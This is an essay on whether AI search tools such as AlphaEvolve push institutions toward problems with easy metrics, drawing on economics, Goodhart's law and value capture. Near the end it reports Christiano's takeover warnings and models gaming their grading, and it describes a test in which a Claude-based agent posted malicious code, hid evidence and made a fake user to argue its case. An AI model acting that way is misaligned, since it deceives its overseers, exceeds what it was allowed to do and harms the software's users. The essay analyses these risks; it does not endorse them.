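# Does automated discovery bias institutions toward problems with easy metrics?

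## What automated discovery needs, and what would count as bias

Automated discovery is the use of AI to search for new algorithms, proofs and designs. A system proposes many candidate solutions, tests each one and builds on the best, with little human work per attempt. The method depends on an evaluator, a program or procedure that gives each candidate a score. A search can barely start unless its evaluator is automatic, fast and cheap to run, but with such an evaluator it can test thousands of candidates in a few days.

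Institutions have some goals that are easy to score and others that are not. A transport agency can compute how many minutes a new timetable saves its passengers, but it has no agreed way to compute whether the timetable is fair. Fairness, understanding and resilience are hard-to-score values, meaning that institutions care about them but have no agreed, easy way to measure them. If search becomes very easy for goals with a score and stays hard for the rest, research bodies, funders and infrastructure operators may drift toward what they can score. Even if they do, we need a standard to judge whether the drift is a mistake.

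### The search loop

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person decides what the system should achieve, and the system works out how. The person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes the evaluator, a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher means better.

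*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. An evaluator for this puzzle could run the candidate program, read the arrangement it outputs, and check that the small hexagons don't overlap and that they all fit inside the outer one. It would then return the negative of the outer hexagon's side length, so that a tighter packing earns a higher score.

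From there the loop runs by itself. The system picks a parent program from a database, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model outputs an edit, which lists lines to remove and their replacements. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, the evaluator scores it, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a varied stock, because a search that only refines its current best tends to get stuck. To save computing time, the system can start with a few easy tests and drop weak candidates before running the slower tests.

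The evaluator steers this search and, by checking every candidate, filters out the plausible mistakes that language models make. That is how a loop built on an unreliable model has still produced new mathematics and savings in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues call the automated metric "a key advantage" for AlphaEvolve but "also a limitation", since it puts work that needs manual experiments out of scope. They concentrated on mathematics, computer science and system optimization because problems there usually permit automatic scoring. So the first team to use the tool chose its problems partly by whether a score was available, and it had a sensible reason to.

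Other parts of the loop have turned out to be easier to replace. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. Its own design lets a coding agent freely direct the search and look up past attempts, but the agent still needs scores to work from. Each task in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) took about four days on 16 graphics processors and $2,500 in model fees. The paper ranks the choice of metric among the most important design decisions because the search will "relentlessly try to optimize for it".

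### Which problems qualify

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026). The company now has to tell customers which problems are worth bringing, and Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* set three conditions:

- The customer must be able to express the problem and its constraints completely in code.
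- The space of possible designs must be very large or irregular. Problems with few options, or with the simple mathematical structure that ordinary solvers handle well, do not fit.
- The customer must be able to measure a solution's performance automatically, typically within a few minutes.

A companion guide, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, is stricter about the third condition. It recommends roughly ten minutes or less per evaluation and no more than three to five metrics. It also rules out human judges: "If a person must judge a solution's quality manually, AlphaEvolve cannot search on it." A customer without a numerical measure should construct a surrogate, a calculation or simulation that stands in for the real measurement and is easier to run. For matters of taste, an expert can choose between pairs of outputs, and a statistical model fitted to those choices can provide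 the score. Google supplies the language models and the database, but Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves the evaluator to the customer, so the institution's own staff must define what counts as good in a form that a computer can calculate.

Other builders limit their systems to nearly the same kinds of problems. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system confined to "scorable tasks" such as forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, where a standard formula grades each forecast. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy for AI to learn: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. From here on, "scored problem"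 means a problem whose evaluator is automatic, fast and cheap to run.

Many scientific problems are unsuited to automated discovery simply because candidate solutions take too long to test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, timed the final check on one of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication results at 0.7 milliseconds. Testing a fast-charging scheme on a physical battery takes about four days, roughly half a billion times as long, and a large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours. Slow evaluation is becoming less of an obstacle. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed evaluations of 20 minutes or less on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve could use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Liu and colleagues had language models write fast stand-in evaluators and corrected them against real results. On average over five design tasks, this method reached 99% of a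 baseline's improvement with 59% fewer real evaluations.

All of this helps with quantities that are slow to measure. A battery's life has a right answer that everyone will agree on after enough charging cycles. But waiting longer can't settle whether a timetable is fair until somebody decides what fairness means, and the people who use the timetable may never agree on that. Faster computers therefore do least to supply Wei's first property, agreement on what a good solution is.

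### Objectives, constraints and proxies

Institutions met this difficulty long before AI, in operations research, which uses mathematical models and data to choose among courses of action. The field took shape in the Second World War. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, define it as "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions". The professional society INFORMS now defines it more loosely, in *Operations Research & Analytics*, as a scientific process of turning data into insight for better decisions. Morse and Kimball treated the quantitative basis as only part of a decision. They wrote that politics, morale and tradition are "often important but impossible to express in numbers", and they made the executive responsible for adding such things before deciding.

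An objective function is the quantity that a model tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable answer must meet. The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* gives a small case with three foods, corn, milk and bread, and asks for the cheapest day's eating. With *c*, *m* and *b* as the servings of each, the objective is to minimize the cost in dollars:

0.18*c* + 0.23*m* + 0.05*b*

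The constraints set limits on calories and vitamin A, and allow at most ten servings of any one food:

2,000 ≤ 72*c* + 121*m* + 65*b* ≤ 2,250

5,000 ≤ 107*c* + 500*m* ≤ 50,000

The answer is ten servings of milk, ten of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. It is correct, but hardly anyone would want to eat this diet because the model doesn't include taste or variety. The modeller could add some variety crudely by capping milk at nine servings, which raises the minimum cost by 20 cents, to about $3.35. Taste is harder to add because the modeller would first have to quantify it.

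Calories and vitamin A are proxies here for a healthy diet. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they actually want. Most evaluators outside pure mathematics contain at least one.

### Three effects in one hospital

Imagine a hospital with ten analysts working to improve its services. Five work on problems with a ready score, such as operating-theatre timetables and drug stocks. The other five work on how doctors explain a diagnosis and how wards care for dying patients. The hospital then buys an AI search tool.

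A **selection effect** is a change in which problems the institution takes up. Timetabling projects now take days and produce a figure that a manager can show to the board, so three analysts move to them from the work on communication and dying. This is a selection effect even if the new timetables are excellent and the metric is flawless, because the hospital has stopped working on those other problems.

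A **substitution effect** occurs within a problem that the hospital has already taken up, when people or machines pursue the proxy at the expense of the goal. Suppose the analysts want emergency patients to get timely care, and they score each queueing rule by the average wait to see a doctor. The search finds a rule that lowers the average by moving minor cases through very quickly, but a few badly ill patients wait longer than before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in protein design. They trained a proxy to predict how brightly a fluorescent protein would glow, then searched for proteins with high predicted scores. As the search moved away from the proteins used to train the proxy, predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence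 fell to about 2.9.

A **redefinition effect** is a change in the goal. After some years, the hospital's annual plan defines good emergency care as a short average wait, and managers who joined after the hospital adopted the tool have never known another definition. No one is cheating and the hospital meets its current standard, so a nurse who objects that the sickest patients are waiting too long seems to be raising a different subject.

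Reducing one of the three can increase another. If the analysts weight each patient's wait by how ill the patient is, substitution shrinks, but emergency queues also become better suited to automated search, which may strengthen selection. Redefinition tends to hide the other two because it removes the standard people would use to notice them.

Selection is the main question. Engineers who build these tools work on substitution. Google Cloud, for example, advises customers to give any incorrect candidate a failing score, however fast or efficient it is. Nothing comparable guards against selection. People choose the problem before the loop starts, so improving the evaluator won't bring in a problem that nobody submitted.

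### When a shift is a bias

When a tool makes some work cheaper, an institution can rightly put more effort into that work. If a hospital can now afford to redo its operating theatre timetables for the first time, it probably should. A shift toward scored problems therefore counts as bias only if it is larger than the institution's own values would justify.

The share of effort that went to scored problems was *s*₀ before the tool arrived and *s*₁ afterwards. The share the institution would choose if it knew the new costs and gave every benefit, scored or not, the weight it believes that benefit deserves is *s*\*. The shift is *s*₁ − *s*₀, and the bias is *s*₁ − *s*\*.

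In the hospital, *s*₀ is five analysts in ten and *s*₁ is eight, so three have moved. If the hospital on reflection would want seven, the excess is one analyst. If it would want eight, there is no bias. It might also want only three, because three people with the tool can now do what five did, which frees two for the wards. The excess is then five, which is larger than the shift of three.

The last case is a real possibility. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the tuning of one piece of AI training code from months of engineering to days, and they expect the engineers to spend the saved time on higher-level problems. Kuro Games, a games company and one of the customers Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, likewise says that the tool frees its engineers for work only people can do. But another customer, the software firm JetBrains, says it can now routinely test optimizations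 that were once too time-consuming to explore, which sounds like more scored work. These remarks come from a developer's paper and a sales announcement, and none of them documents how the engineers spent the saved time, but they do show that the shift could go either way.

The old share *s*₀ is not necessarily the right benchmark, since the hospital may have neglected its timetables for decades, or may already have been favouring whatever it could count. The share can also fall while effort rises. If the team grows from ten to twenty, hard-to-score work could drop from half to 40% and still gain three people. The most serious problem is that a hospital that has come to equate good care with short waits will report an *s*\* that matches its behaviour. *s*\* should therefore reflect the values the institution held before the tool arrived, or those it would still endorse after hearing from the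 people the score leaves out, though reasonable people can disagree about what those are.

The shift is much easier to observe than *s*\*. The best way to find out whether easier access causes researchers to change problems is through experiments and natural experiments in which a tool or dataset suddenly becomes easier to get for some researchers but not others. Publication records cover far more of science, but researchers who adopt AI may already have preferred measurable questions. Surveys are the most direct way to estimate *s*\*, because scientists can be asked what they would work on if every kind of result were equally easy to produce and to show, but they would be guessing about their own choices.

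Economic models can identify conditions under which a sensible manager would let effort shift too far, such as when promotion depends on visible results, but they cannot show how often those conditions hold. Philosophical argument helps mainly to explain redefinition and why a change of goal that everyone involved accepts might still be a loss. The record of operations research shows what institutions did with quantitative tools over decades, including what happened when the omitted values later caused practical problems. But its analysts were scarce and expensive, and historians may have studied its failures more than its routine successes.

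The uses of AI search so far are the most direct evidence on this question, but also the easiest to misread. Because AI search works only on problems that can be scored, it would produce a long list of successes on such problems whether or not the institutions using it were biased. To tell whether they were, one would need to know what those institutions dropped, postponed or never began.

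## Economic models of effort moving toward scored work

When a tool speeds up scored work, each hour of that work yields more, which gives an institution a reason to do more of it. But the institution also needs fewer hours to get the results it already had, and it can spend the spare hours on something else. Economists have a standard way to work out which effect is stronger.

### How much time scored work should get

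Suppose an institution spends L_S hours on scored work and L_U hours on unscored work. A new tool multiplies the results of each scored hour by *k*. The total value of the institution's work is

V = [a·(k·L_S)^r + (1−a)·L_U^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of scored results. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one kind of result can make up for less of the other. In the earlier hospital example, σ would be high if shorter theatre queues made up well for badly explained diagnoses, and low if good timetables were worth little to patients who didn't understand their treatment.

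The institution does best when the last hour spent on either kind of work adds the same value. That happens when

L_S/L_U = (a/(1−a))^σ · k^(σ−1)

The exponent is σ−1 because the institution now wants k^σ times as many scored results for each unscored one, but each scored result takes 1/k as long as before.

The best split of time depends heavily on σ. Suppose *a* is 1/2, so that the institution splits its time equally before the tool arrives, and the tool makes scored work four times as productive. Scored work should then get 80% of the time if σ is 2, but only 33% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1, the two reasons cancel and the split stays equal.

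Neither shift is a bias, because both follow from the institution's own values. Bias enters if the institution acts as though scored results were worth more, relative to unscored ones, than it really believes. If it overweights them by a factor *w*, the ratio of hours grows by w^σ. With *w* at 1.5, the shares of time that go to scored work are:

| | Best share | Share with overweighting |
|---|---|---|
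| σ = 2, before the tool | 50% | 69% |
| σ = 2, with the tool | 80% | 90% |
| σ = 0.5, before the tool | 50% | 55% |
| σ = 0.5, with the tool | 33% | 38% |

The factor w^σ does not contain *k*, so in this model a more productive tool does not increase the distortion in the ratio of hours. When σ is 2, the gap between the actual and the best share of time for unscored work shrinks from 19 percentage points to 10, but the shortfall grows as a proportion of the best share. With the tool, the institution should give 20% of its time to unscored work and gives 10%, so half of the unscored work it should do is missing, compared with 38% before. When σ is 0.5, the missing proportion falls from 10% to 7%.

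Automation would enlarge the distortion itself only if it also changed *w* or σ. It could plausibly move *w* in either direction. A search that produces a precise saving overnight gives managers something to show, and after some years they may come to care about the figure for its own sake, a change philosophers call value capture. But people may also stop being impressed by savings that anyone can produce overnight. The best-developed economic argument for a rise in *w* concerns how employers reward their staff.

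### Rewards for what an employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

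In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the bonus for another hour no longer makes up for the fatigue. This fatigue also makes each hour of the unmeasured task more burdensome, and no bonus compensates for that, so the worker spends less time on it.

A sensible employer will allow for this. Take the simplest version, in which the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker would do some of both. The best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is then

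bonus = B₁ − d·B₂

B₁ is what an hour on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth. The displacement rate, *d*, is the number of unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth $40 to a school and an hour of essay writing is worth $50. If every extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of writing, the best bonus is $15, which is $40 minus half of $50. If it displaces 48 minutes, the best bonus is zero. Beyond that point, the school would do better to discourage test preparation, even though it is useful. If teaching one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger than $40.

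In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder who renovates a house, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and will divide those hours as the owner asks. If the owner offers a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays slightly more than an hour spent on detail and is no more tiring, so the builder puts every hour into speed. This result depends on the assumption that the builder doesn't care which task the hours go to. A builder who took pride in the details would move only some hours to speed for a small bonus.

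Some firms seem to keep rewards weak where part of the job is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where independent franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They also cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the model, although they could have other causes. They suggest that employers often understand the danger, and an employer who does would keep *w* close to 1.

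Automated discovery could still raise the rewards for scored work by making it easier to measure. A bonus tied to an unreliable measure makes a worker's income depend partly on luck, and most workers want compensation for that risk. More accurate measurement reduces the risk, so in the model the best bonus for a useful measured task goes up. An institution that writes an evaluator for an AI search also gets an accurate measure of its scored work's results, possibly a better one than it had when the same work depended on an engineer's judgement.

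Part of the resulting shift toward measured work would be efficient, since the employer in the model has already allowed for the unmeasured task. The shift becomes a bias when whoever sets the reward doesn't suffer the consequences of the neglected work. For example, a funder might reward a hospital for documented savings and never hear from the patients whose diagnoses nobody explained.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to split the tasks between jobs. If two identical workers share many small tasks, the employer should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to the other, with weak rewards. The worker with the unmeasured tasks then has no bonus to chase. The hospital could have some analysts work only on timetables and others only on the care of dying patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can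 separate tasks, because quality and quantity often belong to the same piece of work.

Splitting jobs protects the time of each analyst who works on the wards, but the director still decides how many of these analysts to employ. If the board judges the director by documented savings, the director has the same incentive to favor scored work as the teacher with a test-score bonus. The board might reduce this problem by reserving a fixed number of posts for unscored work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can't reward a task can instead restrict the activities that compete with it.

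### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The teacher in this model neglects writing, but the test may still measure basic skills well. This differs from Goodhart's law, which is about cases where the measure itself becomes unreliable.

In the early 1970s several central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The money supply can be defined in many ways, and each bank chose the measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

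In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He says it often holds because people change their behaviour to meet a target, and because the authorities who set the target want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. The broader version, which applies to any measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the name now covers several distinct kinds of failure. Some of these can happen without dishonesty, as the protein search by Liu and colleagues showed.

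The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from the evaluation of social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This goes beyond Goodhart's original remark because it covers damage to the work as well as to the measure.

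Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When some police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed. An employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

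Of these examples, the employment office is the closest to a selection effect. The placements were real, but the measure changed which clients the staff chose to help. A research institute that counted solved problems could similarly shift its effort toward problems that an AI search can solve.

Automated discovery also creates a new opportunity for the kind of pressure Campbell described, because the staff who use the search usually write its evaluator. They have good reason to make it strict when managers use the scores only to improve a design, but if the scores also help divide next year's budget, they have a reason to choose an evaluator on which large improvements are easy to find.

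Inflated scores distort how an institution divides its time, even when it weighs everything correctly, because they lead it to misjudge *k*. Suppose it believes the tool has made scored work four times as productive when the true figure is two. With σ at 2, it will give scored work 80% of its time instead of the correct 67%. With σ at 0.5, it will give scored work 33% instead of 41%. So Goodhart's law doesn't always push effort toward scored work, because an institution that thinks it has already achieved most of what it wanted there may move on too early.

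### Bottlenecks

Much of the recent economics of AI in research suggests a low elasticity of substitution (σ). On this view, research needs many different steps, and a large improvement in some makes the others more valuable because they now limit overall progress.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research project as many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The results of these tasks combine in the same way as scored and unscored work did above. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated σ at about 0.5 in the median field and below 1 in every field. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so applying them to machines requires an extra assumption.

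When σ is 0.5, the share of the research budget that should go to machines is

machine share = 1 / (1 + ((1−γ)/γ)·√C)

Here γ is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, and *C* is how many times more cost-effective they are than people at those tasks. If machines do half the tasks and are four times as cost-effective, they should get 33% of the budget, as in the earlier illustration. If they become a hundred times as cost-effective, their share falls to about 9%, and the rest goes to the work that machines can't do.

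The gains in progress are also limited. If machines start with a one-third share and become infinitely productive at their existing tasks, research in Jones's model advances only 2.25 times as fast. The speedup falls to 1.44 times if AI performs only half of those tasks and microscopes and other equipment do the rest. Economics provides an informal check, since a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

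*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so poor performance at any stage holds back the whole. According to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), AI is currently strongest at design, particularly where the search space is huge, the objective is clear and there is enough data. These are close to the conditions for a scored problem. In drug discovery, researchers must still choose a disease target before such a search can begin.

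In 2021, the AI system AlphaFold gave biologists predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, which let economists look for bottlenecks in practice. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of experiments to determine protein shapes hardly changed, even though finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists used the predictions as starting templates for their experiments.

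Hill and Stein also found no rise in early-stage drug research on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had newly revealed, though this result is noisy and covers only three years. They suggest that more basic research has to happen first. They are more cautious about explaining why the experiments continued, since many of the scientists who run them have tenure and may have kept doing what they trained for out of preference rather than because the experiments had become more valuable.

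If bottlenecks are as strong as these models imply, cheap search should eventually push a well-run institution toward unscored work. But this depends on the unscored tasks staying unscored. In Jones's formula, if machines are still four times as cost-effective but come to perform 80% of the tasks instead of half, their share of the budget rises from a third to two thirds. Better AI can therefore lower the machine share by improving at old tasks or raise it by taking on new ones. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but faster progress could prove them wrong.

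The order in which AI takes on new tasks may also depend on measurement. Agrawal and colleagues note that AI benchmarks tend to favour tasks that a machine can do alone over tasks where it helps a person, possibly because help is harder to test. If developers improve what they can benchmark, AI may keep taking on new tasks in scored work, while better tools for unscored work come later.

The estimates of σ also describe steps within a project, whereas a selection effect concerns the choice between projects. A drug needs a good target, a good molecule and a successful trial, and none of these can replace another. A hospital's timetables, by contrast, can keep improving for years while its doctors get worse at explaining diagnoses. Jones argues that bottlenecks exist between projects too. A longer life, for example, requires progress against many diseases, because the failure of any one organ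 can be fatal. That gives society a reason to spread its research widely, but a laboratory that specializes in one disease has little reason to respond to these bottlenecks.

A bottleneck attracts effort only if somebody notices it. When a promising molecule fails in a clinical trial, the company learns that something earlier went wrong, even if the company had no score for the judgement that chose the target. An unfair bus timetable produces no such failure, because the buses still run and the timetable still saves the minutes that the evaluator counted. Bottlenecks therefore protect unscored work best when it is a step toward a result that people will eventually see, and they do much less to protect fairness and other things that an institution values for their own sake.

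## The argument that measured targets replace the values behind them

The economic models treat an institution's values as fixed. A hospital director who neglects the wards to earn a bonus still knows that the wards matter, and would do more for them if the bonus changed. After a redefinition effect, changing the bonus would have much less effect, because the director no longer sees anything missing.

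### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher Nguyen defines value capture in three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate their decisions, and they don't adapt it to their own situation. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen adds that a technology can also present the simplified version.

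The main example is American law schools. Some used to specialize in academic research or corporate law, while others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to read about the schools or visit them, which led many to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Then *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose research Nguyen draws on, studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most gave it up.

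The administrators may have kept their old values and responded to incentives, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Some applicants also responded to incentives, since employers care about rankings, but most seemed to care about the rank itself.

Incentives explain even less in another of Nguyen's examples, from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. Its designers published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking. No concrete reward depended on it, though they may have wanted the prestige.

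People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it hasn't. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which people still describe their values as before but apply them through the metric. An academic may sincerely say that research is about truth and understanding, yet judge every paper by its citations. A hospital could keep compassion in its mission statement but base every budget decision on waiting times.

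Nguyen argues that people can lose something even when everyone involved accepts the new goal. In this account, an institutional metric has to work in many offices and for many years, so its designers leave out whatever varies from place to place or takes judgement to see. People who adopt the metric as their own value also adopt those omissions, which someone else made for administrative convenience. In return they get clear feedback, motivation and an easy way to justify themselves. Nguyen accepts that this is sometimes a good trade.

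Automated discovery only partly fits this account. An evaluator has to return a score within minutes, so it may leave out even more than an annual ranking does. But the institution's own staff usually write it, and they can fit it to local values and change it when it misleads them. Value capture is more likely among later staff who inherit the evaluator and never learn why their predecessors chose what it measures.

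### Why institutions want numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professions turn to fixed numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement. People often assume instead that officials quantify things to imitate physics, or because experts have gained too much power.

*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes how some leaders of American accounting argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a company's figures were often misleading by themselves and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgement. Government regulators worried that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories. The accountants largely lost the argument, which Porter takes as a sign of how weak their profession was.

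Cost-benefit analysis has a similar history. It began in the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Congress did not check the Corps's sums very closely at first, because members of the relevant committees wanted projects for their own districts. But electricity companies and railroads saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, and sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, also wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and their methods of counting benefits contradicted each other. They fought over the dam for more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only way to prevent more such fights, and the government increasingly brought in economists to apply them.

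If Porter is right, the institutions most attracted to automated discovery will be those that have to defend themselves to suspicious outsiders. A public funder can show a hostile legislature a measured saving more easily than it can explain why a panel of experts found a project promising. If automated discovery made such savings easy to produce, it would be more useful to that funder than to a foundation that answers to nobody.

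The unmeasured considerations behind the Corps's early projects included the wishes of congressmen, and a strict calculation may well have served the public better. An engineer could also follow the rules to get through a hearing while privately thinking that they overlooked a project's real purpose, so the history does not show that the measure changed what engineers themselves valued.

### Christiano's argument about trial and error

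Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that AI could let measured targets determine the direction of a whole society. The first part of the post makes roughly this argument:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can easily measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is different, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. It requires an understanding of what one is doing and why.
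2. AI widens the gap between these kinds of goals by searching through vastly more strategies than people could try.
3. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and AI strengthens this tendency.
4. People now influence the future by thinking and talking about what they want. Their reasoning becomes weaker compared with methods refined by trial and error.
5. People try to direct the new methods by giving them proxies, but strong optimization eventually separates the proxies from the real goals. A police force told to reduce complaints, for example, ends up suppressing them.
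6. For a while people notice such failures and repair the proxies. Eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to repair, so the repairs also rely on trial and error toward something measurable.

As a result, easily measured goals set society's direction, although nobody decided that they should. Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. He is describing what could happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend.

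In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent warning. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026), he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

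This danger is closer to the second part of the 2019 post, about AI systems that seek influence, than to institutions gradually losing sight of their goals, though the two share a cause. Field reports that speakers at the lectures warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence and created a fake user to argue its case. That resembles the resistance to repair that Christiano expected in 2019, but one incident in a test can't show how often an institution's own tools would behave this way.

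If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, the slow replacement of values by measured targets may matter less, because most institutions may face much larger problems before they have time to forget their old goals.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops an institutional version of the argument, in which no AI system has to seize power. It claims that economies and states serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials who will carry out their orders. If AI can do this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

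Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws could make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many such steps, each of which seems reasonable to whoever takes it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a problem that can arise without value capture. The law school applicants came to want something different, but institutions could also stop responding to people who kept all their values.

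The same thing could happen on a small scale when an institution adopts automated discovery. A planner who draws up a bus timetable by hand may notice that it strands the night staff of a care home and move one bus by ten minutes. The agency never asked for this and may not know about it. A search that replaces the planner will protect the night staff only if somebody has included their needs in the evaluator. So the agency could lose a value it never wrote down because it replaced the person who acted on it.

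### The weakest step

AlphaEvolve and similar systems already illustrate the claim that AI strengthens search toward measurable goals. People will rely on methods they don't understand, but that isn't troubling in itself. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that most people already live this way and would be baffled by an Amazon warehouse, but trust that someone is making decisions that serve goals they like.

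The argument depends most on its last step, that people will lose the ability to notice and repair bad proxies. If they keep that ability, they may waste some effort on the wrong targets, but they can recover. The last step also has the least evidence, because it concerns systems more complex than any that institutions have had to correct.

The argument succeeds if AI remains worse at hard-to-score work for long enough that people can't, or no longer want to, go back, even if it later catches up. Suppose 15% of a hospital's staff leave each year and only those who worked there before the search tool arrived remember the older idea of good care. After two years, 72% of the staff still remember it, but after ten years only 20% do. If AI took two years to become as useful for explaining diagnoses as for easily scored work, many of the staff would welcome it. By year ten, few of them might still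 consider explaining diagnoses part of their job, however good the tool was.

These figures are illustrative. Forgetting could be slower, because new staff learn from older colleagues and from patients, or faster, because people who remember the old goal can also come to care about the new one. Even after everyone at a hospital has forgotten the old goal, a scandal or a new director may bring it back.

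A whole society might find it harder to recover. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have delegated most work to billions of AI systems, they would have no other way to do it, and the systems could stop them from reversing the change. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) proposed five ways society could become stuck with the wrong goals. One critic replied that none of them would plausibly lead to a permanent catastrophe unless the AI systems sought power. This objection to the most extreme version of the argument seems right, but it matters less for a research funder, which could neglect important work for twenty years without causing a permanent catastrophe.

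### Objections

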